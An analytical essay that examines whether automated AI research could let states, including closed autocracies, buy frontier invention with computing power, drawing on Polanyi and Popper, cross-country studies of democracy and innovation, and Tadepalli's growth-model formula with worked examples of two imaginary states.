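# Whether automated AI research lets states buy invention with computing power

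## The argument and its six premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to do research, and they run on chips that money can buy. Governments have never been able to buy research so directly. They could pay for laboratories, but the inventions came from scientists, who learned from other scientists, argued with their superiors and could move abroad if they disliked the terms. A state might have several hundred thousand advanced AI chips but few researchers who are free to publish, argue or leave. If AI systems can do the work of such researchers, and more chips mean more such systems, the state might be able to buy inventions that its own scientists could never have produced.

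The argument is about frontier innovation, which means inventing things that nobody has made before. Many scholars think open societies, meaning countries with free inquiry, free speech, competition and limits on rulers' power, have an advantage at this. Copying a jet engine that somebody else designed is catch-up, which closed societies have often managed. "Compute" is the field's word for the computing power of AI chips, counted either in chips or in the operations they perform.

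### The premises

No single author makes the whole argument. Its parts turn up in political science, think-tank reports and company policy papers. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Open societies have an edge in frontier innovation.
2. AI systems can do the work of researchers.
3. The amount of such work grows with compute.
4. More of this work yields more invention.
5. A state can get the chips and the AI models whatever its institutions.
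6. The state will let the systems pursue and report what they find.

If all six hold, a state rich in chips can buy frontier invention, and open societies lose an advantage they have relied on.

The economic premises are that AI systems can do research, that compute can multiply those systems, and that their work leads to inventions. If any of these is false, nobody, democracies included, can turn computing power into inventions. The premises about access and political permission determine only whether a closed state can do so. The premise that open societies have been better at inventing determines whether they have a lead to lose. If autocracies have invented just as well all along, automation gives them a new tool without eroding anyone's advantage.

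"The work of researchers" includes both science and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, divides research on AI into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing time, and engineers' tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment and fixing bugs. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI systems were helping mostly with engineering. The help that a state short of free scientists needs most is largely with scientists' tasks. It needs research taste, the skill of choosing problems, approaches and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort.

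AI's share of the work has grown since then. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, assesses how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, interprets it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that the share drops below half after accounting for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have wanted for its sped-up researchers. This disagreement matters for working out what AI labour can do by itself, but it matters less to a state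 with money, which would buy chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments.

More research does not necessarily lead to more invention. A thousand copies of one AI system may all pursue the same poor idea or write untrustworthy papers. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, warns of mass-produced, weakly validated papers that clutter the literature and that later AI systems may build on.

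Permission to pursue and report findings is a real concession from a government that punishes unwelcome ones. An AI system studying crop yields may conclude that the official harvest figures are false, and officials who train it not to report this may also spoil the research. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Paradox* goes further and argues that the contest between the United States and China depends mainly on political culture rather than computing power.

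### What money can buy

Invention in a field is compute-purchasable when more compute reliably yields more of it and a state can buy nearly everything else it requires. An occasional lucky discovery after heavy spending does not meet this definition. If doubling the compute reliably raises output by only a tenth, invention is still compute-purchasable, but expensive. It can also require other inputs that a state can buy, such as electricity, laboratory equipment and hired technicians, but it cannot depend on something that nobody can sell. Most fields will fall between fully compute-purchasable and not compute-purchasable at all, and a field's position can change as AI systems improve.

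Anyone with money can buy steel. A railway builder who knew no metallurgy could order rails to a specification and get the same rails as an expert. A research tradition can't be bought this way. It consists of teachers who pass on judgement, colleagues who will tell you that your result is wrong, and institutions that keep paying people through years of failure. A government can fund all of this and still have no research tradition thirty years later.

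The essay series The Intelligence Curse gives three reasons why even individual researchers are hard to hire well. Judging talent in a field usually takes talent in that field, so a rich outsider chooses badly. Proven talent is scarce, and the best people often care more about their own mission than about salary. The essays argue that AI would remove these obstacles because anyone with enough money for chips could run copies of the same star researcher, and the copies would work on whatever their owner assigned. A qualification in the essays deserves more weight than it gets there: AI systems follow orders this readily only within the limits set by their training, and a state that obtains a foreign model did not set those limits.

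Daniels and Chang (2021) also use the railway comparison in *National Power After AI*, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Just as railways helped nations with access to steel, they write, AI tools for science would favour nations that have the best scientists and engineers or can attract them. The disagreement is over whether AI multiplies what human researchers produce, which makes good ones more valuable, or replaces them. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that Daniels and Chang offer as an example, partly did both. It took over a slow, skilled laboratory procedure, which let the biologists who no longer had to perform it get more done.

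### Three uses of compute

The same chips can do three kinds of job. Training compute goes into the final training run of a model that people will use. Inference compute runs the finished model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, most of which are discarded, often in small trial training runs.

An AI system that does research runs on inference compute, and it uses more the longer it "thinks". In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the host Jordan Schneider says that when models take minutes or an hour to answer instead of seconds, a country needs far more computing capacity to benefit.

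A state that wants inventions in AI must therefore divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Tadepalli explains that each use depends on the other, because ideas remain guesses until they are tested, and chips set aside for tests sit idle without good ideas. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that leading AI companies already use more of their compute to develop their next models than to serve customers with their current ones. Outsiders seldom see the exact split, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists as one of three figures the company wants the public to be able to follow.

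In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Most companies and many governments could not afford this, but a large or oil-rich state could.

### AI research and other invention

The argument is strongest for automated AI research, meaning research on AI that AI systems do wholly or largely themselves. The experiments run on computers, so researchers usually don't need a laboratory, a patient or a harvest to find out whether a new training method improves the trial model. AI companies also hold detailed records of how such research goes, which they can use to train AI systems to do it. The argument should therefore be judged separately for AI research and for invention in general. Toner and colleagues make this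 separation by defining "AI R&D" as scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, which excludes materials science and drug discovery.

Workshop participants disagreed about whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Some found it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at most other things. Others expected each new field to require long additional work. The answer depends largely on sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and on how much a field relies on serial experimentation, where each trial must finish before anyone can design the next. A chemist with a thousand brilliant assistants, for example, still has to wait for the reaction. Simulation and robotic laboratories might shorten the wait, though nobody yet knows in how many fields.

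Money helps with some of these obstacles but not others. *AutoResearch AI* lists proprietary data, specialised tools and high-quality experimental facilities among the decisive bottlenecks of frontier science, all of them expensive and unevenly distributed. A state can buy a microscope, but it can't always buy another country's clinical records. So states might be able to buy invention with computing power in AI research, while invention in medicine still depends on human work or physical experiments.

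The two cases are still connected. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. If that is right, a state that buys progress in AI also gets some progress in those fields as a by-product.

### Von Knebel on democracy, Anthropic on compute

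Von Knebel (2026) makes the political half of the case most fully in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted. On this account, rulers shared power partly because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. Democracies lasted because they did better than dictatorships at growth and innovation, at war, and at handling information. Automation weakens each of these supports. Armies of drones need fewer willing conscripts. AI that can process a whole country's data may relieve the information overload that hampered Soviet planners. To the extent that AI systems do the innovating, von Knebel sees "prima facie no good reason" to expect democracies to be better at it.

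Von Knebel concedes that scholars dispute whether democracies innovate more, and that human talent remains a bottleneck in AI development. The reasoning has a further gap, because removing a democratic advantage would only make autocracies equal, and something else would then have to decide who wins. It is also not obvious that the advantage disappears when machines do the work. The first example of AI-driven innovation in this part of the paper is protein folding, a breakthrough made by human scientists at DeepMind, a London laboratory. Some of the democratic advantage may now lie in building the AI tools.

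Anthropic suggests computing power as the deciding factor, but for the opposite political purpose, since it wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. In its account, a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, which are software changes that get the same capability out of less compute. Each improvement raises the value of every chip the laboratory owns, and this feedback grows stronger as AI models take over the research. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and from there into a lasting lead in AI.

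The argument depends heavily on the claim that the advantage compounds. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if a new trick helps two laboratories equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays a tenfold gap. For the gap to widen, the richer laboratory must keep its discoveries to itself for a while or get more out of them than its rivals do. Yet Anthropic's paper objects at length that Chinese companies harvest American advances through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such leaks slow the compounding. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it competes with those companies and the paper calls for tighter export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips abroad.

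According to the compounding argument, the advantage goes to whoever has the chips, whether or not they are a democracy. For now, most of the chips are in open societies.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that compute determines who invents has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a state with enough chips will invent almost regardless of its people and institutions. In the weak version, compute matters more than it used to, but talent, data and freedom to inquire still matter a good deal. A state that already has excellent researchers can benefit from compute even if only the weak version is true, but one that has silenced its researchers or driven them abroad needs the strong version to be true.

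*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes close to the strong claim. It treats compute as the dominant input to AI, a physical thing that governments can control, and likens it to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. But its subject is AI capability, which is a long step from invention in every field. Anthropic's paper calls talent, data and algorithms irrelevant if compute is insufficient. This can sound equally strong, but it implies only that compute is necessary, not that it is enough. The same paper calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class, so the contest it describes is between two sides that both have good researchers.

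Anthropic's account of what drove past progress has also shifted. In May 2026 the company wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years, while still calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The statements are consistent if finding better algorithms takes experiments that use a lot of compute. In that case more chips still lead to progress, though more through experiments than through ever-larger final training runs, and the buyer also needs people or AI systems with the judgment to choose which experiments to run.

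The weak claim has plenty of support. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* observes that compute has mattered "on every margin discovered so far" and that no company working towards advanced AI has ever had enough of it. In an older survey, conducted when only humans could do AI research, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked more than four hundred AI researchers what held them back. Compute was not the main answer, and the researchers cited talent more often as important to their projects.

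IFP puts the American advantage over China at about ten to one in AI compute and about eight months in the capability of the best models, which gives a rough measure of what extra compute achieves today. An eight-month lead is useful, but it is modest for ten times the chips if progress depends almost entirely on chips. IFP explains that distillation narrows the gap, and cites an industry estimate that stopping it could add roughly seven months to the lead.

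## Why open societies are thought to have an edge in invention

The idea that open societies invent better took much of its modern form in Britain around 1940, when scientists argued about whether a government could plan research. The argument was about who should choose the problems scientists work on and who may tell them they are wrong, and it had little to do with elections. A state that buys chips to run AI researchers will face both questions again.

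### Bernal, Polanyi and the planning of science

John Desmond Bernal, an Irish-born crystallographer and a communist, wanted science to serve society deliberately. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) blamed hunger and most disease on outdated political and economic systems, and thought science made possible "a unified and co-ordinated and, above all, conscious control" of social life. His 1939 book of the same title, according to Pielke's *In Retrospect* (2014), treated usefulness as the central purpose of research and praised the Soviet Union as a state where science fulfilled its proper function.

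Within science, Bernal wrote, "Not orders, but advice, determine action", and people collaborate because each needs the others' results. The critics could agree with that, but they objected to letting anyone outside science set its goals.

The best-known reply came from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who had visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and disliked what he saw. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) imagines several helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails because few pieces in any one share fit together. Putting a director in charge would reduce the group's ability to that of one person. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to the new possibilities created when another places a piece. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading published results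 and adjusting their own plans.

A director can't know enough to run science, because no scientist can judge more than a small part of it. But most can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlapping judgements link even distant fields such as astronomy and medicine. Polanyi wanted this "scientific opinion" to determine who gets posts, grants and space in journals. A ministry can't replace it, and it can't foresee which research will be useful either. In January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell for technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

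The anecdote offers evidence both for and against planning research. Nobody could have planned relativity for the sake of the bomb, but the American government did plan the bomb, in secret and in a hurry. Polanyi allowed for such cases by excluding industrial and government laboratories from his argument and accepting that there are emergencies in which scientists willingly work on public tasks.

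Some of Polanyi's other evidence is weak. In 1945 and 1946 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, drew up lists of neglected subjects for universities to take up, and the universities ignored them. Polanyi took this as proof that no central authority can improve on scientists' own choices, but the failure of one half-hearted committee proves much less. He also credited all Soviet scientific progress to original minds choosing their own problems, which meant that no success of the planned system could count against his argument.

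Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, finds a gap in the jigsaw argument too. The argument shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. Fehér also points out that Polanyi's case covers only pure science, the search for knowledge for its own sake. In applied science, where outsiders set the task, Polanyi thinks direction does no harm and may even help. Much of what a government would want from AI researchers, such as better batteries or missiles, falls under applied science. The pure science behind it is mostly published, so closed states can read it as well as anyone.

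The clearest evidence of harm came from Soviet genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected Western biologists' account of heredity, won the support of the political leadership, and by Polanyi's count the Soviet Union stopped genetic research for twenty-five years. A pamphlet by the Society for Freedom in Science (1953), which Polanyi helped to found, argued that politicians cannot judge scientific questions, so when they control appointments the advantage goes to the "schemers and wire-pullers" they listen to. The pamphlet is partisan, but its explanation applies to any political system in which people who can't follow a scientific argument have the power to end it.

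### Popper on criticism, Schumpeter on routine

The philosopher Karl Popper saw the ability to end arguments as the main danger. He thought that science advances when people propose bold guesses and others try to refute them, so its reliability comes more from public criticism than from any one scientist's fairness. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) illustrates this with a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on a desert island and fills volumes with careful research. Crusoe still doesn't have science in the full sense, because nobody else is there to check his results or correct his prejudices. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) draws on Popper for the claims that central planning stifles initiative and that censorship stops the exchange of ideas.

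The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected all this to matter less with time. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he predicted that innovation would become routine work. Teams of trained specialists would turn out whatever their employers required, in predictable ways, and the daring individual would lose importance. If Schumpeter was right, a government that wants inventions needs only to hire such teams. The argument that states can buy invention with computing power makes much the same prediction, with AI systems in place of the specialists.

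Schumpeter's prediction that innovation would become routine seems to have come true only for late-stage development, judging by how universities and companies divide the work. Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Academic freedom and innovation* that early research, where nobody knows what will work, benefits from letting researchers follow their own ideas, while late-stage development needs focus and suits a hierarchy. For a closed state to buy frontier innovation, early research would have to become routine too.

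### The statistical tests

Economists call the claim that democracies innovate more the "Popper hypothesis", and three tests of it give conflicting answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, found that democracy promotes innovation and that autocracies generally do worse. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, also found that democratic countries innovate more, but that democracy itself has no direct positive effect. Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Democracy's limited impact on innovation*, found no significant link in developing countries. Yoon's and Audretsch's teams studied particular freedoms instead.

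| Study | Sample | Measure of invention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 132 countries, 1980–2017 | Patent and trademark applications | Democracy has a positive effect |
| Gao and colleagues | 156 countries, 1964–2010 | Patent counts, citations and originality | No direct positive effect |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 61 developing countries, 2013–2020 | Output score in the Global Innovation Index | No significant effect |
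| Yoon and colleagues | 121 countries, 2000–2010 | Patents granted in the United States | Small positive effect through free information |
| Audretsch and colleagues | 157 countries, 1900–2015 | Patent applications and citations | Academic freedom has a large positive effect |

The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. Gao's team used American patent data, whereas Wang's used World Bank data on patent and trademark applications. A new trademark may protect only a brand name, so Wang's measure includes a good deal of ordinary commerce. American patents are a stricter measure of invention, but they leave out inventions that were never patented in the United States.

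The methods also differ. Gao and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a country after it democratises with the change over the same years in countries that did not. This removes the effect of any permanent advantage, such as a group of very old universities. Wang and colleagues used the generalised method of moments, which accounts for a country's earlier record of innovation and uses past values of the data to avoid mistaking effects for causes. That mistake is easy to make here because wealth may produce both democracy and patents, and new technology may create a richer public that demands political rights.

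Ahmed and colleagues also used the generalised method of moments and found no effect, so the choice of method can't be the whole explanation. Their sample probably matters more. It covers only eight years, in which few countries changed their institutions much, and it leaves out every rich democracy.

None of these three studies tests the premise about frontier innovation very well. Most countries invent little that is new to the world, whoever governs them, so averages over 130 or more countries mainly describe such places. Knowing whether elections raise patenting in a poor country is of little help in judging whether a rich autocracy could have invented the transistor.

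The two studies of particular freedoms are more useful. Yoon and colleagues measured the free flow of information with an index of press freedom, and market institutions with an index of economic freedom. Each additional point on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with a 0.93-point higher score on the information index, and each point on that index with about 0.5% more patents. These figures imply that a twelve-point move from autocracy to democracy yields about 6% more patents through freer information. Market institutions added about 1%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But in one breakdown of the results, the remaining effect of democracy was negative and the two channels together offset only about 16% of it, so the study is better evidence for the benefits of free information than for those of democracy.

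Academic freedom has a much larger estimated effect. Audretsch and colleagues used an index based on ratings by more than 2,000 experts of, among other things, how freely scholars can choose their research and exchange their findings. A rise of one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was associated with 41% more patent applications two years later and 29% more citations of a country's patents five years later. The increase in patent applications fell to about 32% after the team adjusted for income, population and migration. The results largely held when the team analysed countries with many patents and countries with few separately.

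Causation is still hard to establish. The team used a country's earlier level of democracy to predict its academic freedom, to check that general political freedom was not producing the result. This works only if democracy affects invention through academic freedom alone, which is disputed. Even so, the evidence moderately supports the premise if the edge comes from freedom to research and exchange information, but gives it little support if the edge comes from democracy itself.

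### China and the king's dilemma

China fits these averages badly. It scored below 0.25 out of 1 for academic freedom in 2021, near Iran and Saudi Arabia, yet its companies lead the world in electric vehicles, batteries and commercial drones.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that autocrats faced a "king's dilemma". Tight control keeps a ruler in power but holds back innovation and growth, while loosening it may release forces that bring the ruler down. Lind (2025) argues in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* that China's leaders found a way around the dilemma, partly by studying Singapore. They kept firm political control but opened selected parts of the economy and the universities, an approach Lind calls "smart authoritarianism".

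Lind describes these methods further in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). The government paid for education on a huge scale and let students and scientists travel and join international research networks. It allowed a large private sector under party supervision. Censors came to rely less on outright bans than on slowing access to unwelcome information and burying it under other material. Police became more selective, stopping trouble early instead of crushing it in public. China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of Japan, Germany and France.

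This refutes the old claim that autocracies can only copy. It is weaker evidence against Polanyi's argument, because much of what Lind describes gives researchers some of what they have in open societies: foreign colleagues, decent universities and employers other than the state. Lind also does not claim that autocracies are better at innovation than democracies, and says that China's growth has slowed and its productivity record is uneven. The model also includes periods of tighter control. A crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 destroyed a great deal of wealth before the government eased off.

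China no longer lacks AI researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the past decade's trend continues, China could have twice as many as the United States by 2028. China also accounted for nearly 70% of AI patents granted worldwide in 2024–2025, though the Council warns that having more patents does not necessarily mean having more impact.

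So a closed state with plenty of chips and no good scientists is more like a rich Gulf monarchy than China, which has the scientists but far fewer chips than the United States. Lind names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the governments to which the Chinese model appeals. Automated researchers might give the rulers of such states an easier way out of the king's dilemma than China's approach, because they don't need to travel and don't organise protests.

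### Which parts of the edge a state could buy

The edge of open societies has several parts, and a workforce of AI systems would supply some of them much more easily than others.

Chips replace the number and skill of researchers more directly than they replace the other advantages of open societies. If the economic premises hold, a state short of scientists would need more chips instead. China dealt with its shortage slowly, by training people, and now produces more science and engineering doctorates than any other country. A state with a small population could not have done that, so it has the most to gain from automation.

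Open societies also attract talented people from abroad, and Lind counts their universities' appeal to the brightest students among their remaining advantages. A state that repels foreign scientists could use AI systems to do the work those scientists would have done. But it would still lack the unpublished know-how that scientists carry between laboratories, which a model can learn only if someone has written it down where the model has access to it.

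Human scientists can emigrate, so a government that fears losing its physicists has a reason to leave them alone. Some of the freedom scientists have under autocrats may rest on this fear. An AI workforce would remove that fear, so buying AI researchers could make conditions worse for the human scientists who remain.

A state that buys chips must still decide who chooses the research problems and divides the compute among them. If officials choose, Polanyi's objection applies in full, because the whole workforce can do no better than the people directing it. Officials could let the AI systems choose instead, but this would work only if the systems have good research taste. Rulers might find this easier than giving professors the same freedom, since professors who get used to freedom in the laboratory may start asking for it elsewhere. The coordination that Polanyi described should not be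 an obstacle, because thousands of AI systems can read one another's results immediately, while human scientists often wait months for a journal to publish a result.

Open criticism is harder to replace. Copies of a model can check one another's work, and a fresh copy may well catch a slip in a calculation. But all the copies share the blind spots from their training, and on those points a state with ten thousand copies of one model is like a lone researcher whose work no one else checks. The state could reduce this problem by using models from several makers.

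Buying more research capacity would not have helped Soviet genetics, though, because the country already had competent geneticists who knew that Lysenko was wrong. They lacked permission to say so and a government that would listen. A million AI geneticists would have faced the same obstacles, and censors might also have kept them from reaching the right answer.

The harm from lacking free critics would vary a great deal between fields. A government may have strong views about economics, epidemiology or the causes of a famine, but it has little reason to care which training method produces the better model, and its preferences do not affect the score in a trial run. The lack of free critics therefore probably harms a closed state least in AI research, the field where automation has the best prospects.

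Polanyi would not have put competing funders on the list, because he thought the number of funders makes no difference as long as each follows scientific opinion. But scientific opinion is sometimes wrong, and someone with an unpopular idea then needs a second place to apply. By Polanyi's own account, quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance after Max Planck discovered it in 1900. Even his favourite example of sensible allocation, the physics chair at Manchester, depended on universities competing for the best people. The chair went in turn to Ernest Rutherford, Lawrence Bragg and other leaders of quite different fields.

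Even von Knebel, who doubts that the democratic edge will survive automation, traces the democracies' lead in military research to competitive civilian markets. Automation alone would not supply such competition. AI systems can staff rival laboratories, but they can't make a ruler tolerate rivals, and a government that owns all the chips is a single funder however many systems it runs. It could give blocks of chips to independent institutes and let them disagree with one another and with the ministry. But the institutes would have to trust the government not to take the chips back, and China's treatment of its technology companies in 2020 showed how quickly such a government can reverse its policy.

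## How far computing power can replace researchers

A ruler willing to leave AI researchers alone still has to know how much research a given number of chips will produce. The third premise is that this amount grows with compute. Economists have long studied the same question for human researchers, and their work starts from the fact that the same number of researchers makes slower progress as a field matures.

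### Ideas get harder to find

In many growth models of the early 1990s, technology improved at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its researchers would double its growth rate for good. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. Research had expanded enormously, and growth had not sped up. Jones changed the model to fit, and economists now often write it in roughly this form:

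growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find, so each one per cent increase in A takes more effort than the last. Growth therefore slows if R stays constant, and a field can grow steadily only if R keeps rising.

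In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how fast research is getting harder by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers. This ratio was falling everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they estimated the fall at about 5% a year for crop yields and much the same for cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

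A government that buys one large block of AI researchers should therefore expect a burst of progress that fades. To keep up the pace, it has to keep adding researchers, though in most fields not very fast. Research productivity in chip density fell by 6.8% a year, so research effort had to double about every ten years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If chips could do every part of a researcher's job, a rich state could easily add enough computing power to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas in chip design or plant breeding. The margin would be smaller in AI research, because the field moves so quickly and uses up its easy ideas sooner.

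### When AI can do only some of the tasks

The Jones model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. This common assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A government that plans to make up for missing talent with a million copies of a mediocre model relies on the same assumption.

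Tadepalli instead splits AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. People can do every task, while AI can do only some. Four quantities then determine how much research gets done:

- α is the share of tasks that AI can do at all.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- X is effective compute, the number of researchers whose work the chips can match on the tasks AI can do. It equals the stock of inference compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software, so a state with better software gets a larger X from the same chips.
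- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far plenty of work on one task makes up for too little on another. At 0 it doesn't help at all. Between 0 and 1 it helps somewhat, but the neglected tasks still hold back the whole.

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's GATE model of automation, and admits that nobody has estimated it for AI research.

A sensible research director puts all the chips on the tasks AI can do and, at first, all the people on the rest. Research capacity, counted in researchers, is then:

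R = ( α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

As α rises, the chips spread over more tasks and the people concentrate on fewer. When α reaches X/(L+X), every task gets the same amount of work, whether AI or people do it. Past that point, the director moves some people back to tasks that AI could also do, the bottleneck disappears, and capacity is L+X.

Before that point there is a limit to what chips can achieve. Because σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, and the first term shrinks towards zero as X grows. What remains is a ceiling that not even unlimited compute can exceed:

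L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times L when AI can do half the tasks and about 367 times L when it can do nine-tenths of them. A state with no researchers has a ceiling of zero until AI can do all the tasks.

### Two imaginary states

Suppose State A has 10,000 researchers and effective compute worth another 10,000. State B has only 1,000 researchers but effective compute worth 100,000. Tadepalli's formula gives them these capacities:

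| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | State A | State B | Gain to B from doubling its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.25 | 16,500 | 2,100 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 5,500 | 3% |
| 0.73 | 20,000 | 19,800 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 68,200 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 101,000 | 98% |

B has ten times A's compute, but when AI can do half the tasks, B has only about a quarter of A's research capacity. At that point, doubling B's chips would add 3% to its capacity, while doubling its 1,000 researchers would add more than 90%. B overtakes A once AI can do just over 73% of the tasks, and at 90% it has more than three times A's capacity. A state can therefore buy invention with computing power only once AI can do most of the tasks, but the advantage then grows quickly. A government that bought chips early and got little research from them could not conclude that the plan had failed.

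How long the change takes depends on how fast α rises. Tadepalli infers that speed from AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes in half of its attempts. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that pace, AI would go from doing half of research tasks to doing nine-tenths in under eight months.

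That is probably too fast. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, and real research projects last for months. Anthropic's count of its own work rose more slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the company's AI systems did 1% of its research and development on their own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. The share they did not do on their own shrank by about a quarter in those five months. At that rate, the same rise from half to nine-tenths would take more than two years, which is still short compared with the decades China spent training its scientists.

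The point at which B overtakes A also depends on σ, whose value is little better than a guess. Tadepalli allows it to range from 0 to 0.83. If σ is 0.83, B passes A when AI can do 60% of the tasks, but if σ is 0, meaning that abundance in one task can't make up for scarcity in another, B passes A only when AI can do 95%.

The quality of B's researchers matters at least as much. The formula counts a researcher in B as equal to one in A. But the tasks AI learns last may well be those that need research taste, and B may have few people who can do them. If only 100 of B's 1,000 researchers can, B doesn't overtake A until AI can do about 90% of the tasks.

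B overtakes A only because A is short of chips. If A had the same effective compute as B, its capacity would be about 43,000 at α = 0.5 and 110,000 at 0.9, higher than B's in both cases. The United States is closer to this case, since it has many chips and many researchers. The advantage of having the researchers still shrinks, from eightfold to 1.6-fold. Automation can therefore reduce an open society's advantage in talent without reversing it, provided that the society buys chips too.

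### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. X covers only the chips that run AI researchers, but experiments need chips from the same stock. If both states set aside half their chips for experiments, B's capacity at α = 0.9 falls from 68,000 to 42,000 and A's from 20,000 to 15,000, so B still leads comfortably. But half the chips may not be enough to test so many researchers' ideas, and published estimates of how well research labour can replace experiments range from very well to not at all.

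Two other omissions may lead the model to understate how useful chips could become. The formula would treat an AI system that chose research directions better than any human only as a cheaper way of doing that task, so it leaves out most of what superhuman research taste might achieve. Tadepalli also assumes that some tasks are left to humans at every level of technology. If AI could do all of them, L would no longer be a bottleneck, and a state with chips but no scientists could compete.

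Chan and colleagues estimate how large a fully automated workforce might be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a research benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, which they widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic. But even 2 million is so many that, while AI could do only half or three-quarters of the tasks, a leading company would already be close to the most it could gain from AI researchers. More chips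 to run them would then add little, but more capable AI would add a great deal.

The formula also assumes that ten times the chips do ten times the work on any task AI can do. Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, are evidence against this. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates that each further 1% of speed took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People had put in work worth about $250,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and several stronger ones have come out since.

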